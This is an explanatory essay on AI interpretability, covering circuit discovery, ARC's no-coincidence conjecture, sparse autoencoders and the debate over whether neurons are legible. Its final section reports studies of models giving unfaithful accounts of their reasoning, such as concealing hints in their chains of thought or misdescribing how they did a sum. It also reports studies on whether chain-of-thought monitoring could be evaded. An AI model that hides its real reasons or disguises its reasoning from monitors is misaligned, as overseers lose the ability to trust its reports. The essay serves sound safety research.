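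In a 2025 paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the computational complexity of finding circuits. Suppose an engineer believes that one small circuit produces all of a network's outputs, so she could switch off the rest of the network without changing any of them. In the worst case, checking this for every input is as hard as the problems above, because the part she switched off might encode a puzzle and affect the output only for the one input that solves it. Work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

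The worst case becomes more relevant if a network's workings have been hidden on purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, takes this possibility seriously. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

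### More than one explanation

A network can also have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they started from algorithms and looked for them inside the networks, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of one network.

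Two algorithms can always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, and a network might contain activations that fit both. For example, take a rule that outputs yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. One algorithm checks that at least one condition holds and then that they do not both hold. Another checks whether the first holds without the second, or the second without the first.

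Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that someone who sees only a decision and its explanation cannot tell which of several accounts is true. Méloux and colleagues had full access to the network and still could not settle on one. How much this matters depends on what the accounts disagree about. If they all agree that an applicant's refusal depended on her debts and not on her postcode, that answers her question. If the circuit in one account uses the postcode and the circuit in another doesn't, researchers need further tests to choose between them, and Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary tests. Nobody can list every possible account of a large network, so it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size.

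Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Both methods are *complete*: the shares add up to the difference between this output and the output for some baseline, such as an average customer. They are also *linear*, so if a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for fairly rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

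A model might score customers only by how many credit cards they have. If the average customer has two cards and scores 50, and an applicant with five cards scores 58, a complete method has to give her cards a share of +8. She might conclude that a sixth card would raise her score further, but the share would also be +8 if the score had peaked at four cards and was already falling. She could find out by asking the bank to run the model again with six cards. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running a model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods, once people have decided exactly what they want to know.

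### Proofs about systems

Charlesworth's theorem rules out self-comprehension in the strict sense of producing correct proofs about oneself. It belongs to a setting that Brcic and Yampolskiy call "halting games", which concern whether programs stop.

A simpler example than Charlesworth's shows how self-reference limits such proofs. Suppose a system proves only true statements, and a program searches the system's proofs for one that settles whether the program itself will ever stop. If it finds a proof that it will stop, it runs forever, and if it finds a proof that it will run forever, it stops. Either proof would mean the system had proved something false, so neither exists. The program therefore searches forever, as an outsider who trusts the system can work out. Such limits apply to a system meant to settle every question of this kind about itself with certainty, but not to explanations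 that may sometimes be wrong.

Proofs can also help to explain a network. The lender in effect gave the applicant with 70 points a short proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does something similar for whole networks. It proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers.

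The most laborious proof runs the transformer on every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that is 64⁴, or about 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the transformer works. A shorter proof might use the idea that the transformer attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. This proof needs to check only those two steps, but it has to allow for everything the idea leaves out, so it might guarantee only 80% accuracy for a transformer that is right 99% of the time.

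Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. They also used the guarantee to measure the understanding, since a more faithful account leaves less error to allow for and so gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. A wrong account can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, so nobody has to take the account on trust.

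The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation leaves out five effects that can each change the lead by up to 3 points. In practice these effects mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all five reducing the lead at once, by a total of 15 points, so it cannot guarantee that the right answer stays ahead. Gross and colleagues met this problem in single-layer transformers, and suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens.

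### Whether striking regularities have reasons

ARC is developing estimates of this kind. They rest on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights, so on this view something about its structure must account for its success.

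Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which convert each string of bits into a different string and can therefore run backwards. Take a circuit that operates on 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand would do so on average, and the chance that none would is

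(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits nevertheless have this property, such as one that flips every bit. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that accepts any circuit with the property, of any size, when given the right reasonably short hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC's weaker version is still open, and ARC suspects that even if it is true, nobody could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics.

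Proving the conjecture would not refute Yampolskiy, because the hint only has to be something a program can check. ARC says it does not seek explanations that people can understand, because it considers it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. It hopes computers could use the explanations it does seek to estimate the risk of rare failures, or to detect when a network gives a good answer for an unusual reason. If this worked, people could benefit from an accurate explanation even if nobody understood it.

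### From ten weights to 432

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of tiny networks as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's own attempts to explain three networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For ARC, an explanation is an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its weights, without assuming that the network will perform on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

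The smallest network has ten weights and compares two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is right if two quantities are equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails on only about 1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 12,900 inputs, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

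To decide whether this amounts to full understanding, ARC adds up how surprising the facts used in the explanation are. Finding that a weight is positive counts as one bit, like correctly calling a coin toss. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Here the total was about 40 bits, which plausibly matches that amount.

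The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one too, though it is less sure. The third has 432 weights, takes ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number before the latest one. ARC used the same idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate, but could not show that the trained network works the same way. Most of the other neurons are densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximations grew with the neurons' complexity, much as they had for Gross and colleagues.

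The problem was still open in August, when ARC's Jacob Hilton gave a talk about these networks. In its abstract, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), he writes that they "can be remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

A network with 432 weights can be partly explained in one sentence: "It gives the position of the second-largest number." This explanation correctly predicts 95.3% of the network's answers, but it leaves out when the network is wrong and why it is right so often. Leaving out when it is wrong could be serious in a system that people rely on.

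ARC's success with the smallest network is also weak evidence about large ones. ARC checked the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so the same method could not work for a language model. ARC's easier target for larger networks, introduced in *Competing with sampling*, is that an estimate derived from the weights should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. ARC thinks reaching even this target for the network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough.

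It has reached the target for some much larger networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training. In May 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method that tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Ten thousand random inputs are too few to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event, but with similar computation the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that this could eventually make it more efficient to train networks to avoid rare but serious failures.

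The method relies on the weights being random. Training creates dependencies among neurons that the method does not track, and an explanation of a trained network would presumably have to describe them. ARC hopes to give the method these dependencies as hints, updated at each training step. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

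In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director says he thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a model with trillions of weights. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the model was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

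## Whether the parts of trained networks can be read

A language model can have more than a million neurons. ARC seeks a full account of a network's accuracy, but most researchers who study neurons ask only whether each one has a function that a person can describe. For years, most of them believed that individual neurons usually did not. In October 2026, one of the people who helped establish that belief announced that it was based on a mistake. If he is right, the engineers of a loan network would at least have readable parts to build an explanation from.

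### Several concepts in one neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023 responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An engineer who sees only that such a neuron is active cannot tell which kind of input activated it.

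The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the overlap with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". That is still only three concepts for three neurons, but a fourth neuron makes room for three more:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
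|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| violin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By the same scheme, 1,000 neurons could represent 499,500 concepts, one for each pair. Neuron 1 fires for cats, chairs and rain, so it looks polysemantic. But the pattern across all four neurons identifies the concept if only one is present. A text about a cat and a violin makes all four fire, and so does a text about a chair and a tax. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

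Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical part of a network that tracks entropy. The part becomes more active when a gas is warmer and when two separate gases mix, because entropy rises in both cases. An observer who lacks the concept of entropy wrongly concludes that the part must be polysemantic.

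### Splitting activations into features

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and training sets W, D, b and c. In a common version, training minimises

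‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ makes fewer of them active. Given the activations 1, 1, 0, 0 from the table, a successful autoencoder would set the "cat" feature to 1 and leave the other five at zero.

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers used this method to split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

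The early success did not carry over well to larger models. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the autoencoders also missed a lot. When researchers replaced the activations at one point in a model with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several such replacements, and might degrade the model further.

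Researchers can also find plausible features where none exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI research, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Because these networks have learned nothing, a feature's sensible-looking label is weak evidence that training put the feature there.

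### Tracing a circuit

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a method called circuit tracing to study how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. They first trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer of neurons computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They then ran the model on a single prompt and added a correction wherever the transcoder's output differed from the model's. They also held fixed the model's attention, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. With attention fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a weight, and the contributions can be added together.

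One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, "Austin". If "Texas" and "capital" had activations of 3 and 2, and weights to "Austin" of 2 and 1, they would contribute 6 and 2. If the correction contributed another 2, the graph would explain 80% of the input to "Austin" and leave 20% unexplained. The researchers tested their account by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

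This explanation is short, easy to understand, and faithful enough to predict the result of an intervention. But Anthropic's researchers reported that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the successes were surprising, including one in which the model gave a wrong account of how it had done a sum. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas".

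Researchers later found that they could trace some circuits without training a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method directly to neurons and needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to trace a circuit. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. One reason, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), is that many transcoder features each match a single neuron, firing when it fires and having the same effect. The other features vary with the random numbers used in training the transcoder, though they represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does.

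### The claim that neurons were legible all along

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and others. The paper introduced the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts. Its main example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

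The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no legible neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

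If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the smaller networks should have had more of it, so this result is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because sorting photographs is a much narrower task than a language model's. The retrained version is also a different network from the one that puzzled researchers. Its legibility shows that the mixing was avoidable, but doesn't show that the original was easy to read.

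For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

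The contrast with 1.7% in 2023 is less dramatic than it looks, because the audits used different models, tools and standards. Cammarata himself says the share depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In many cases where it seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

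Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding to related cases step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

A clever person can connect almost any two concepts by a chain of small steps, so finding a chain after looking at the examples is not enough evidence of a real connection. The history of training is better evidence. If the neuron detected "iy" first, then "diy", and the full phrase last, the connection is part of how the network learned. Cammarata says he has seen this pattern wherever he has looked, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns readers not to rely too much on his overall percentage.

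### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Cammarata and four colleagues published a more technical study in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model contains groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

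That is a modest change on average, but Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders applies here too. Training lowers the loss more and more slowly, so even a small rise in loss can undo the benefit of a lot of computing power. An average can also hide a few cases that depend heavily on the weak activations, and those may be the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, then grouped the cases that work in the same way. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second use for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

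The third part of the study is the most relevant to explanation because it tests whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model, given only the description, was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is impressive because a vague or accidental description would not help anyone write such a passage.

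The 95% figure depends on the comparison with random text. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Neurons also fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, then in 1,000 passages the judge will probably find the one real case but also raise about 50 false alarms.

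Simulation is a stricter test because it uses the size of the activation. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, then restored it with activations that a model predicted for each token from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the increase in loss that a perfect simulation could have undone. For instance, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the simulation from the description would undo a little under 0.006.

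### What a neuron adds to the answer

All this evidence starts from the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron contributes when it fires. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the *residual stream*, the running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words this addition makes the model more likely to produce.

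One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

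This weakens the old objection that a neuron with many triggers must have many meanings, but partly by using a narrow definition of meaning. The Gospel writer and the password cracker share little besides a name, so "makes 'John' more likely" accurately describes the neuron's effect without specifying which John the model is representing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens also works mainly on single tokens and in the middle layers.

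Individual neurons could be readable even if superposition is real. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to overlap features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has to carry everything later layers might need, so it is under much more pressure to save space, and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, an engineer could read the neurons one by one and still have trouble following the information that passes between them.

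Researchers can also produce polysemantic neurons on purpose. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models that allow only a few neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Their neurons are very easy to interpret, but polysemantic neurons appeared when the researchers compressed the models. Making the layers moderately wider compensated for the accuracy lost by using so few neurons at once. The approach is close to Rudin's because it builds in legibility from the start. The results also suggest that compression can make neurons polysemantic, even if it did not do so in InceptionV1.

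### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. Two weeks later, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were *dense*, meaning that they have no router and use all their neurons for every token. They belong to four families:

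| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The two measures support opposite conclusions about whether models become more legible as they grow, but the number matters more to a person who has to read the explanation. At ten seconds per description, reading the explanation for a single token without sleep would take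 a day and a half for the smaller number of neurons and 33 days for the larger.

However, nobody would need to read all 286,000 neurons to understand one decision. Those neurons keep the model's whole prediction nearly intact, including the probabilities of words it does not choose, and many presumably deal with grammar and other routine matters. The grammar circuit that Arora and colleagues found needed only about 100 neurons. The study shows that models use more parts as they grow, but not whether the number of parts behind a typical decision grows as fast.

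The study also qualifies the result from Goodfire's own test model. Tigges and colleagues had left the *shared expert*, a group of neurons active for every token, untouched. Their rule kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the routed experts, but it keeps about 18% overall when inneratom-ai includes the shared expert. If neurons are selected from all layers together, 12% are enough.

Some of the apparent tidiness of mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If it sends an expert mostly tokens of one kind, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens by a standard statistical method instead of using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and Cammarata's 90% has not yet been tested directly.

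### Ninety percent or a hundredth of one percent

Several well-known researchers expressed doubts about Cammarata's essay, and *Media Monitor* reports three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall picture. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

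Since Potts wrote, Tigges and colleagues have published tests that make the claim about neurons considerably more than a hunch, but his second point still holds. Nanda's reaction fits his team's earlier conclusion that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules. Labelling most neurons would make more of the network legible, but it would not show how much of the model's behaviour the rest accounts for.

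Hilton's and Cammarata's figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function he can name. Judging by ARC's work on small networks, Hilton would want an explanation of why the whole network performs as well as it does. ARC could roughly describe nearly a third of the neurons in the network with 432 weights, but was far from such an explanation. Neither percentage can be converted into the share of decisions that researchers can explain. Hilton's is best read as a way of saying that much remains to be understood, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

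Cammarata acknowledges that some readers took his claims too far. He says what he announced is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From named parts to an explained decision

In arithmetic, how neurons combine matters a great deal. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found small sets of neurons implementing rules of thumb, such as detecting whether a number in a sum falls within a certain range. Each neuron is readable, but knowing that the first number is between 30 and 40 does not explain why the model answers 95. An engineer who knew what every neuron detects would still have to work out how the model combines this information into one answer.

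The bank's engineers would be in the same position if they labelled every neuron in the loan network. Suppose a neuron labelled "financial strain" fires when the network refuses an applicant. The engineers do not yet know whether it influenced the decision, since it may not have affected later neurons. They also do not know whether it would have been enough without the other neurons, or whether a smaller debt would have led to approval. They can find out by changing the neuron's activation and running the rest of the network, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas.

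Small errors in the descriptions can also add up, as they did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues. Tests on one neuron at a time, like the simulation by Tigges and colleagues, do not show whether the errors will cancel out or together make the descriptions predict the wrong decision.

A better measure would test the explanation of a whole decision. The engineers could replace the activation of each neuron their explanation mentions with the activation predicted from its description, and set the other neurons to their average values. If the modified network still refuses this applicant, they could vary her debts and income to see whether its decision changes at the same points as the original network's. If the two networks' decisions matched on many applications that the engineers had not used to write the descriptions, that would be strong evidence that the explanation is faithful in the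 stronger sense, in which the intermediate steps match too.

The engineers would also need something to compare the result with. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. For the loan network, one alternative is that any plausible set of descriptions would do as well. The engineers could check this by shuffling the descriptions among the neurons. Another alternative is that a simple rule about debts predicts the refusals equally well. If it does, the engineers would need to show that the detailed explanation predicts better than the rule in the cases where the two disagree.

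Even an explanation that passed these tests might be too long. A complete measure would include how many descriptions the explanation needs and whether people who read it predict the network's behaviour better than people who do not.

Researchers also want to explain more than a network's behaviour in ordinary cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that the field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron is based on the text on which someone observed it, and may fail on text unlike any of that. Lindsey says Anthropic's investigators ask what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved and which circumstances drove its decision. His team now also studies models at levels of abstraction other than that of their smallest parts.

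The neurons that nobody can read may matter out of proportion to their number. Even if only 3% are unreadable, a decision that depends on 100 neurons will probably involve a few of them, and those few might contribute almost nothing or determine the decision. Some probably have ordinary functions that better tools will reveal, as happened with the "boat" neuron. Others could resemble the imagined entropy detector, which makes sense only to people who know the concept. Yampolskiy's claim depends on there being a third kind, which tracks something no person could be taught to understand. An audit that records a neuron only as "not understood" cannot distinguish this kind from the other two.

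## Whether AI systems can report their own reasoning accurately

If an AI system could report its reasons accurately, nobody would need to label its neurons to find out why it refused a loan. The bank's network outputs only an estimate of risk, but a bank could instead have a language model assess applications and then ask it about its decisions. The model will nearly always give a reason, though it is harder to establish whether that reason influenced the decision.

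Yampolskiy compares AI systems with people, who often invent reasons for what they do. The best-known evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. When they told him to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, so it produced a reason that fitted the information it had.

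People sometimes report their reasoning accurately. A woman who multiplies 17 by 23 on paper can explain her answer by showing her working, because she used it to get there. She probably can't explain how she recognised her neighbour. The same distinction helps make sense of the evidence on language models.

### A sum done one way and described another

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation of its method did not match its computation. The model makes two calculations in parallel. One estimates the total as roughly 92, and the other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then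 adding the tens.

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this account is behaviourally faithful, since carrying gives the same answer, but its steps do not match the model's. The difference can matter when something goes wrong, because forgetting to carry gives 85, while a poor estimate could make the model's answer ten too high or too low. The model presumably learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written, and nothing in its training forced the description to match how it had learned to add.

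The same year, other Anthropic researchers estimated how often such accounts are wrong in reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and an accurate chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it in 39%.

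Later work showed that the kind of hint matters. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports that across eleven models, the models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but wrote out the computation when using a hint required one. For example, a hint that says "A" requires no computation, but if the hint were a sum whose remainder on division by four gave the right option, a model would have to work out the sum and would usually do so in the text.

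This is only partly reassuring for a loan applicant. A language model can count her postcode against her without any calculation, so an unfair reason may be among those it is least likely to write down.

### When the writing is part of the work

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the calculation goes through the layers once, in order. The results of a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the token that the model outputs, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a calculation has more successive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results.

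If a model can perform 100 successive steps in one pass, a problem that takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, requires at least ten passes. The model has to record its progress at least nine times along the way. These notes serve the same purpose as the paper on which the woman multiplied 17 by 23. They may leave out a great deal, but the model could not have reached the answer without them.

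In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, gives this as one of two reasons developers can learn from reading chains of thought. The other is that models have trouble keeping information out of their chains of thought, even when told to.

He and his colleagues measured this in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. The 13 models they tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet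 4.5 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time. Models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail.

A model that cannot edit its reasoning on request is less likely to be writing it for show. But the tests measure whether models can follow a user's instructions, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for whether they could disguise their reasoning for their own purposes. A model may also omit the professor's remark simply because it never needed to write it down, even if it can't avoid the word "chromosome" when told to.

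How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on training. Some researchers had noticed that chains of thought became more informative early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that this improvement is not universal and depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

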